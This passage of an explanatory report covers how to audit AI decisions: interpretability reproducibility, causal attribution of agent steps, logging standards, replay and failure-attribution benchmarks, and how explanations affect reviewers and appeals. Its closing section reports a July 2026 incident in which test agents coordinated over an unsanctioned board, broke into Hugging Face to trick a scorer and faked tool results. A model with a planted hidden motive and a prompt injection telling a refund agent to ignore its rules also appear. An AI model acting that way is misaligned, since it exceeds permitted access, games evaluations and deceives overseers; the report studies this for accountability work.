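Earlier tests used models with planted behaviour, which is easier to find. The word "tree" stood out because it appeared nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic also describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors with other tools. The applicant's letter openly contains the suspected cause, so there is nothing out of place to find.

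Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly recommend a more modest use of their tool, as a source of ideas that researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues question whether researchers need the tool for this. They described four behaviours from that work to older Opus models without giving the causes. In at least 60% of attempts for each behaviour, the models' first three guesses included the cause that the tool had suggested.

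The readings could be more useful for questions that editing the input can't answer, such as whether a model suspected it was in a safety test without mentioning it. The CHIVE results can't rule that out. The results also don't cover attribution graphs, which trace connections that the three tools leave out.

### Do two analysts get the same account?

A stored account of a model's internal workings is useful as evidence only if another competent analyst would reach a similar one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, using sentences to complete such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" (the right answer is "Mary"). Each analysis was a search for a circuit, the subset of the model's connections that produces the behaviour.

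Analysts must choose how to switch off a connection, how to measure the effect and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale combined settings from published software in 15,840 ways, then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act. Two analyses picked at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour lies mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it lies in the late layers.

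Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. That seems a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens, but is still too high for a document a regulator should be able to rely on. Just over half of the combinations produced no acceptable circuit and were excluded. The preprint covers one model and one task, so the rate for a model that reads loan letters could be quite different.

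Better settings may not remove the problem, because several explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They compared it with two algorithms for that task and found parts of the network that matched each one perfectly.

Mahale proposes that anyone who files such an account should also list the other defensible settings and report what share of them leads to the same statement. In the loan case, a lender that keeps the letter, the prompt and the weights of an open-weight model can compute readings later, when the tools may be better. A lender that uses a hosted model usually can't obtain the activations. Any lender that stores a reading should record the tool, its version, the layer and the tokens examined, and label the result as a hypothesis until a counterfactual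 run supports it.

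## Finding which step of an agent's run caused the outcome

So far, the lender's language model has read one letter and made one recommendation. Suppose an agent now handles the application in four steps. It looks up the applicant's branch, retrieves a credit report, chooses a letter template and files a recommendation. The lender rejects the application, and the log contains every prompt, action and result.

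Even a complete log doesn't show which steps affected the outcome. The credit report may count against the applicant directly, because the lender's software uses it, and indirectly, because the agent reads it before making its recommendation. The log shows that the report came before the recommendation, but the branch lookup and the template did too, so the order of steps isn't enough to establish which ones influenced it.

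### A four-step example with a known answer

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale tests ways of measuring a step's effect on an artificial chain whose workings are fully known. In terms of the loan, the chain is:

1. **Branch lookup.** The agent picks one of two branches at random. Nothing later depends on the choice.
2. **Credit report.** The agent retrieves one of two reports, each with a probability of 50%. One shows a missed payment (1) and the other doesn't (0).
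3. **Letter template.** The agent picks one of two templates at random, and again nothing depends on it.
4. **Recommendation.** With a probability of 90%, the agent follows the report, recommending refusal (1) if it shows a missed payment and approval (0) if it doesn't. Otherwise it does the opposite.

The outcome is the average of the report and the recommendation. An outcome of 1 is a refusal, 0 is an approval, and 0.5 sends the case to an employee. In the applicant's run, the report and the recommendation were both 1, so the lender refused her.

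To measure a step's effect, an investigator has the agent redo that step many times and subtracts the actual outcome from the average new outcome. The result depends on what happens to the later steps.

Suppose the later steps also run again with fresh randomness. After a new branch lookup, the agent retrieves a new credit report, which is clean half the time. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the branch lookup gets an effect of −0.50, the same as the credit report. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so more reruns can't distinguish the two steps.

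The investigator can avoid this by reusing the original randomness. Software makes a random choice by drawing a number. The agent's recommendation follows the credit report whenever the number drawn for it is below 0.9, and in the applicant's run that number was 0.77. If every later step keeps its original number, a new branch lookup changes nothing else, so its effect is 0. A new credit report is clean half the time, and the recommendation then changes with it, so the report's effect is still −0.50.

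| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with original randomness | Direct part | Part through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch lookup | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit report | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Letter template | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

### Direct and indirect effects

The last two columns split the effect measured with the original randomness. To find the credit report's direct effect, the investigator retrieves a new report but holds the recommendation at "refuse". A clean report then gives an outcome of 0.5 instead of 0, so the average is 0.75 and the direct effect is −0.25. The other −0.25 is the report's indirect effect, through the recommendation. If most of a real report's effect were indirect, the lender would need to look at how its agent reads reports.

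The calculation combines a clean report with a recommendation to refuse, a pairing this agent would produce only one time in ten. When the pairing is that unlikely, Mahale treats the indirect part as a bound rather than an exact figure.

The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. A document might support approval directly but lead a later check to raise a flag. In one variant of the chain, the credit report has a total effect of +0.30 and a direct effect of −0.10, so its indirect effect is +0.40, or 133% of the total. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this percentage before noticing that it could exceed 100%. A record should therefore store the signed effects rather than the percentage.

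### A zero doesn't clear a step

If the random number for the recommendation had been 0.95, the agent would have recommended the opposite of whatever the report suggested. It would have recommended approval if the report showed a missed payment and refusal if the report was clean. The outcome would have been 0.5 either way, so the credit report's effect would have been zero, although its direct effect would still have been 0.25 in size.

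This happens in about one run in ten on this chain, and using fresh randomness also gives zero in those runs. The exact cancellation depends on the report and the recommendation having equal weight, and it never occurred at the five other weightings Mahale tested. Nobody knows how often something similar happens in real systems, so a zero from one run is weak evidence that a step did nothing.

A step can also score zero because the agent always makes the same choice there. If the agent always follows the credit report, for example, rerunning the step will produce the same recommendation every time, so the investigator can't tell whether a different one would have changed the outcome. This could be common when an agent runs at temperature zero. The record should therefore state how often the agent chose a different action when the step was rerun. If it never did, the investigator can force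 a different action and see whether the outcome changes.

### The step where the outcome became fixed

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses fresh randomness but adds a rule for choosing between steps. The rule selects the latest step at which having the agent choose again still makes a detectable difference to the outcome, after which the outcome is fixed.

In the motivating example, a customer-service agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that it would be a mistake to blame the step that issues the refund, because the agent had already decided one step earlier.

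Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it selected the recommendation every time. With the original randomness, the credit report had the largest effect in 52 of the 60 runs. The two methods disagreed in those 52 runs because the rule finds the last point at which the agent could still have produced another outcome, while the other method finds the choice that made the most difference. An engineer who wants to add a final safety check needs to know that last point, while an applicant who may want to dispute the credit report needs to know which choice mattered most.

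The rule can also select a different step after a small change to the agent or the test. It selects the recommendation only because the agent has a 10% chance of departing from the report. If the agent always followed the report, the rule would select the report. With only ten reruns per step, it would probably select the report too, because the recommendation's effect of −0.05 would usually be too uncertain to count. An investigator should therefore store the method and the number of reruns with the name of the step.

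Neither method handles two steps that cause an outcome together. Suppose the agent refuses an application only if it both retrieves an outdated policy and misreads the applicant's income. Correcting either mistake would prevent the refusal, so testing the steps one at a time would attribute the whole refusal to each of them. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility among the steps. In an artificial test, two such steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about 0. The three values added up to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91.

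### What the log must contain

Mahale turns the conditions for these calculations into a proposed logging standard with four levels:

- **Level 0** is what the AI Act's logging duties will require, in whatever detail the provider chooses.
- **Level 1** lets someone reconstruct the run. The log contains the order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the rule that produced the decision. Most monitoring tools already manage this.
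- **Level 2** lets someone rerun one step with a different action while the other steps keep their original randomness.
- **Level 3** lets someone challenge the result. The log lasts as long as the technical documentation, someone can assemble all of it, and the analysis reports the cases in which it gave no usable answer.

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most, because at level 1 an investigator can read what happened but can't test why. The main additions are:

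| What to log | What can go wrong without it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers tied to the run, the step and the repeat | An idle step looks as important as the decisive one | None if planned from the start; impossible to add later |
| Outside data that the tools read, with the time | The rerun uses a newer credit report | Storage that grows with the number of runs |
| A label saying whether each tool is safe to rerun | The rerun sends the applicant a second refusal letter | A few extra entries |
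| The model's token probabilities at each step | Estimates of indirect effects become less precise | The most expensive item |

The first entry rules out a common method of producing random numbers, which is to draw them in order from one long sequence. With that method, if the edited run makes one extra tool call, every later step gets a different number from before. The lender can prevent this by calculating each number only from the run's identifier, the step's position and the repeat number.

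Reusing the random numbers isn't always enough. A different credit report also changes the probabilities of the agent's next tokens, so the same random number can select a different token. Mahale simulated this with invented probabilities, moving 18% of the probability to other tokens. Reusing the number selected the same token in 63% of cases at best and 0.4% at worst. A method that uses the old and new probabilities together selected the same token in 82% of cases, the most any method can achieve. This is why records that follow the standard should include the probabilities, although many hosted models don't return them.

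The log should also record when the replay software refused to run a tool. The software can safely rerun a calculator, but not a tool that sends letters or moves money. Shah avoided this problem by demonstrating the method only with imitation tools.

The lender, the model's provider and the credit agency may also each hold part of the log. They would need to use the same identifier for each run and document who holds which part, which the provider can't arrange alone.

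The proposal comes from a preprint by a single author, Mahale, and its methods have been shown to be correct only on artificial chains, where Mahale could work out the answers by hand. Mahale also published a plan to test whether the usual signs of an important step, such as how long it took or how much text it produced, point to the steps with the largest effects. Nobody has run the test, which needs a live regulated system. No provider has tried to meet the standard, so the costs are estimates. The case for recording randomness is still strong, because it costs little at the design stage and nobody can recover the random numbers afterwards.

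### Checking that a replay matches the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how a replay can go wrong when a snapshot omits the randomness, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 intermediate states from a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each state with a fixed script in place of a language model.

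The continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other. The snapshot had left out the position in the random number sequence, so all five started from the same wrong position. Restoring the correct position removed every difference.

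An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the replay was accurate. Comparing final results would also have missed the fault, because they were the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames an earlier step to report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. The experiment doesn't show how much such faults would change a language model's behaviour.

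Even a careful replay of a language model agent's run often ends differently from the original. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that restarts an agent and feeds it the recorded replies from models and tools up to a chosen step. If the agent makes a request that doesn't match the record, the replay stops. From the chosen step onwards, the model and tools run live. The method works only if the operator also restores or isolates any outside data that affects the run.

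SymTrace was tested on 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems. It reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for restarting the whole task. For only 52.4% of the runs did it reproduce the failure in all three attempts. The lender would therefore need to measure replay noise over the agent's whole run.

The recorded beginning of a run also makes it easier to test a correction. Correcting one suspicious step repaired 20.2% of the failures in a single attempt, while the best of three methods that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9%, even with up to three attempts.

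### Asking a model to find the failed step

Rerunning every step of a long run takes a lot of compute, so developers often give the log to a language model and ask where the agent went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 220 failed runs. When the logs contained only the agents' outputs, the best method that only read the logs identified the right step in about 17% of cases. Adding the agents' inputs and settings raised this to 30.3%, and letting the model rerun parts of the task raised it to 33.3%.

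The steps treated as correct answers were uncertain. Before discussing the difficult cases, the experts who labelled the runs had an agreement score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by planting an error in a run, so that they know which step is wrong. *VERSE* (2026) reports that its model identified the exact step in 36.9% of 1,354 runs with a planted error. On 208 failures labelled by people, the model's first choice matched a flagged step in 22.6% of cases, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

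The wording of a planted error can give it away without any diagnosis of why the run failed. *Who&When Pro* is a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and inserting one error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of them. A simple program found it in all 311 by scoring the words of each step separately.

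In nearly all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on the labels learned to rely on this and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. A lender that bought a fault-finding model because of such a high score might find it useless on its own logs.

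Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that an even simpler shortcut, always naming the last step without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. Many failed agents stop before finishing, and benchmark makers label the step where the agent stopped as the cause.

Of 596 failed customer-service runs, only 66 (11.1%) contained an action after which the agent could no longer complete the task. In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped, so no step had made failure unavoidable. For the 66 runs that did contain such a step, always naming the last step identified it little better than chance.

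### Testing a diagnosis by trying it

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the simulated office to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue from there five times. As a control, it does the same with the agent's own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

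The control matters because agents sometimes recover without help. Repeating the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, so without the control, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to work.

Thirteen recent models each diagnosed 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was to blame but ranked eighth at repairing the runs, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for running the correction.

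In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations. Two others told the agent to check an order nine steps earlier, and it succeeded in three of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount just before the email, and the agent failed every time. With the original refund, it had succeeded in three of five. This run could be fixed at more than one step, and a wrong diagnosis made the result worse.

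A model may also choose a different step when asked again. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same 62 runs again, it chose the same step in 74% of them. The lender should store a model's diagnosis only as a suggestion.

All of these benchmarks start from a run that is known to have failed. The applicant's refusal may contain no mistake, so the lender has no correct outcome to aim for, but it can still use the same procedure to find what caused the refusal. If the applicant says the credit report is wrong, the lender can restore the agent's run to just before it retrieved the report, block the tool that sends letters, and do counterfactual runs with the corrected report.

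## How reviewers, affected people and investigators use the records

Suppose a credit officer checks each of the language model's recommendations before the lender sends a refusal. The officer sees "decline" for the applicant, a confidence score of 0.9 and the sentence about irregular income. This information could help the officer notice a wrong recommendation or persuade the officer to accept one.

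### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered law-school admission questions, helped by a system that was about as accurate as they were. They did better with the system's answers and confidence scores than alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their results further, but made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

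Reasons written by language models can have the same effect. In a 2023 experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues, 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. They worked faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with a search engine and were about as accurate, but they put too much trust in wrong explanations. Asking the model to argue both for and against each claim reduced this problem, but people still did no better than with the search engine.

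*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 179 people saw four loan applications from a Dutch lender, each with a model's prediction. Two of the four predictions were wrong. Participants decided each case, saw an explanation and decided again. Some saw feature attributions from LIME, some an if-then rule and some a counterfactual explanation. The researchers also told half the participants that the model was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate.

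| Stated accuracy | Explanation | Correct decisions out of 4, before and after | Agreements with the model out of 4, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Attributions | 2.14, 2.21 | 3.17, 2.90 |
| 96% | Rule | 2.27, 2.23 | 3.13, 3.30 |
| 96% | Counterfactual | 1.70, 1.85 | 3.59, 3.41 |
| 63% | Attributions | 2.13, 2.45 | 3.42, 3.16 |
| 63% | Rule | 2.39, 2.52 | 3.29, 3.23 |
| 63% | Counterfactual | 2.39, 2.84 | 3.16, 3.48 |

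Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 2, and most groups scored only slightly higher. Counterfactuals were the only style that significantly increased correct decisions, by 0.31 on average. Attributions made people agree with the model slightly less often. Participants liked the rules best and the counterfactuals least, so their preferences didn't match what helped them.

The main result is doubtful, however. A participant's decision can count as both correct and an agreement when the model is right, but as only one of these when it is wrong. With two cases of each kind, the correctness and agreement scores can add up to at most 6, but in the last row they add up to 6.32 after the explanation. Either one of the scores or the description of the cases must be wrong, and the group in that row had the largest improvement. Chae and colleagues also had no group that decided twice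 without an explanation, so some of the gains may have come from looking at the cases again.

A lender can run a better test on its own staff by mixing in old files whose recommendations it knows were wrong. It should record each officer's decision before and after the officer sees the explanation. It should also report acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations separately, because an overall agreement rate would combine the two. The explanation is useful if, after seeing it, officers accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more right ones.

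### Explanations and the decision to appeal

Explanations can also change what refused applicants do. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 press release, describes a study in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants then rated their trust and their intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

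| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Explanations also raised participants' confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants' feeling that the court respected them.

The general explanation had 86% of the effect of the specific one (a drop of 0.80 compared with 0.93), even though someone deciding whether to appeal should learn much more from how the AI reached its recommendation than from how it works in general. Participants could not check whether either explanation was true, so a false explanation that sounded equally respectful would presumably have had the same effect.

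Nobody in the study had lost a real case, and people may be more or less likely to appeal when money or freedom is at stake. The press release omits the margins of error and the wording of the explanations, which readers would need to judge how far the results apply to a refused loan.

If the effect carries over, a fall in appeals is a poor measure of whether explanations work. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the rightly refused and half of the wrongly refused appeal, and every justified appeal succeeds. A reassuring letter then lowers the appeal rate to 40% in both groups. Appeals fall from 500 to 400, but the number of people left with a wrong refusal rises from 50 to 60.

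A faithful explanation should make people more likely to appeal when the decision is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a refusal that contains an error, such as an income recorded as 13,000 instead of 31,000. If the explanation lowers appeals equally in both halves, it is calming people without helping them find mistakes.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) supports letting people contest a court's decision both because contesting can correct errors and because it respects people's dignity. A false explanation can hide an error, and it disrespects the recipient by misleading them, even if they feel respected.

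### Choosing the most convenient explanation

An operator that wants fewer appeals can calculate several valid explanations and send the most convenient one. In the loan example, the explanation listed only the applicant's income under one approved baseline and only her missed payment under another. If the lender suspected that its payment records contained mistakes, it could choose the first baseline so that the explanation wouldn't prompt her to check her payment record.

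Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou discuss incentives to manipulate explanations in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023). They distinguish between changing the model or data to influence explanations and picking whichever explanation suits the operator. The second is easier to hide because the model stays the same. Attribution methods also often disagree, which gives the operator many explanations to choose from.

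An operator can also choose a flattering explanation of the whole system. Aïvodji and colleagues called this "fairwashing" in 2019. They searched for simple rule-based models that closely matched a black-box model's decisions but looked less discriminatory. An operator could present those rules as an explanation of the original model.

A simple rule can match most of a model's decisions and still greatly understate a gap in how the model treats two groups. Suppose the lender's language model refuses 60 of 100 applicants who mention an illness and 30 of 100 who don't, a gap of 30 percentage points. A rule that matches 90% of these 200 decisions differs on 20 of them. Each difference can reduce the gap by one point, so the rule may show a gap of only 10 points. An auditor therefore needs to see which applicants the rule and the model treat differently.

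The lender should set the procedure for producing explanations before it makes the first decision. For attributions, the policy should specify the method, the baseline, the sampling settings, the number of reasons and how to handle ties. For a language model, it should fix the prompt and require the lender to keep the first rationale even if a later one sounds better. The lender can give a regulator a hash of the policy so that the regulator can detect any later change to the text. An auditor can then recompute a sample of explanations and compare them with the letters.

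This prevents case-by-case selection, but a lender could still try several policies on old applications and adopt the one that makes it look best. The auditor should therefore repeat the sample with other reasonable baselines and report how often the main reason changes. A fixed policy also can't make a method faithful. If a language model's rationales tend to leave out illness, explanations under any policy that relies on them will tend to leave it out too.

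### What the log showed in the Tempe crash

Investigators of serious accidents have to work with whatever the operator recorded. On 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the software's log to reconstruct the last seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

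| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Nowhere and along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
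| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software had detected her early enough, but it kept changing its classification. Understanding why that mattered requires the system's design as well as the log. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each time it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

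When the software detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. By the end of that second, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

Investigators can also use the logged figures to estimate what an earlier prediction would have changed. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.6 miles per hour and was about 50 metres away. Within the software's braking limits, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left. In a separate simulation, Volvo tested the car's original emergency brakes, which were off while Uber's software was driving. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the brakes avoided the collision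 in 17 of 20 versions of the woman's movement.

Uber supplied the log, so the NTSB compared it with data from Volvo's control modules. The two sources matched on the car's movements. This check did not cover the classifications, which came only from Uber's system.

The board's finding on the probable cause depended on other evidence. The board blamed the human operator for failing to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. In an interview described in the board's preliminary report of May 2018, the operator said she had been watching the driving software's display. But a camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for most of the last six seconds. The display's log showed nothing that required her input during that time.

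Her explanation was plausible, since watching the display was part of her job, and investigators could test it only with the video and logs. A lender that relies on human review likewise needs to record more than a button press marked "reviewed". It could log whether the officer opened the letter and how long it stayed open.

### What the agents' transcripts showed in the Hugging Face attack

In Tempe, the log recorded the classifications and predicted paths that the software used to control the car. Because these helped determine what the car did, investigators didn't need an explanation in words. Investigators of language-model agents may have to rely on the model's written reasoning, which the model doesn't necessarily follow.

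In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

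The investigators' two main sets of records were more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their full chains of thought. To check whether the sets matched, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

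The investigators found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and secondarily a search for answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they wanted to trick the scorer. A language model labelled all the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Asked to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

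The agents' written reasoning explained behaviour that would have looked senseless in a log of actions alone. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that proved success. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those codes. The agents kept searching because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject codes obtained by cheating.

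Their actions support this account. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about the scorer, which would be strange if they only wanted answers for themselves. Admissions of misconduct are also stronger evidence than innocent explanations, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

The trace was not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that agents had faked. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's chain of thought confirmed that the fake had worked, which helped to expose the false trace. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, even though they expected a scorer to read their transcripts. All the fakes found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out less obvious ones.

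The investigators also could not completely rule out tampering with the message board, though they think it was unlikely. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system hosting it. Regular copies stored beyond the agents' reach would have let the investigators check for changes.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its account did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

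OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators when making some drafting and redaction decisions.

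These reservations affect the finding about motive more than the finding that hundreds of agents took part. Investigators could check participation by matching messages and actions across two sets of records, but their evidence of motive was largely what the agents wrote about themselves. A counterfactual run could have tested motive directly by checking whether agents still joined the attack when told that the scorer wouldn't read their transcripts. The investigators couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
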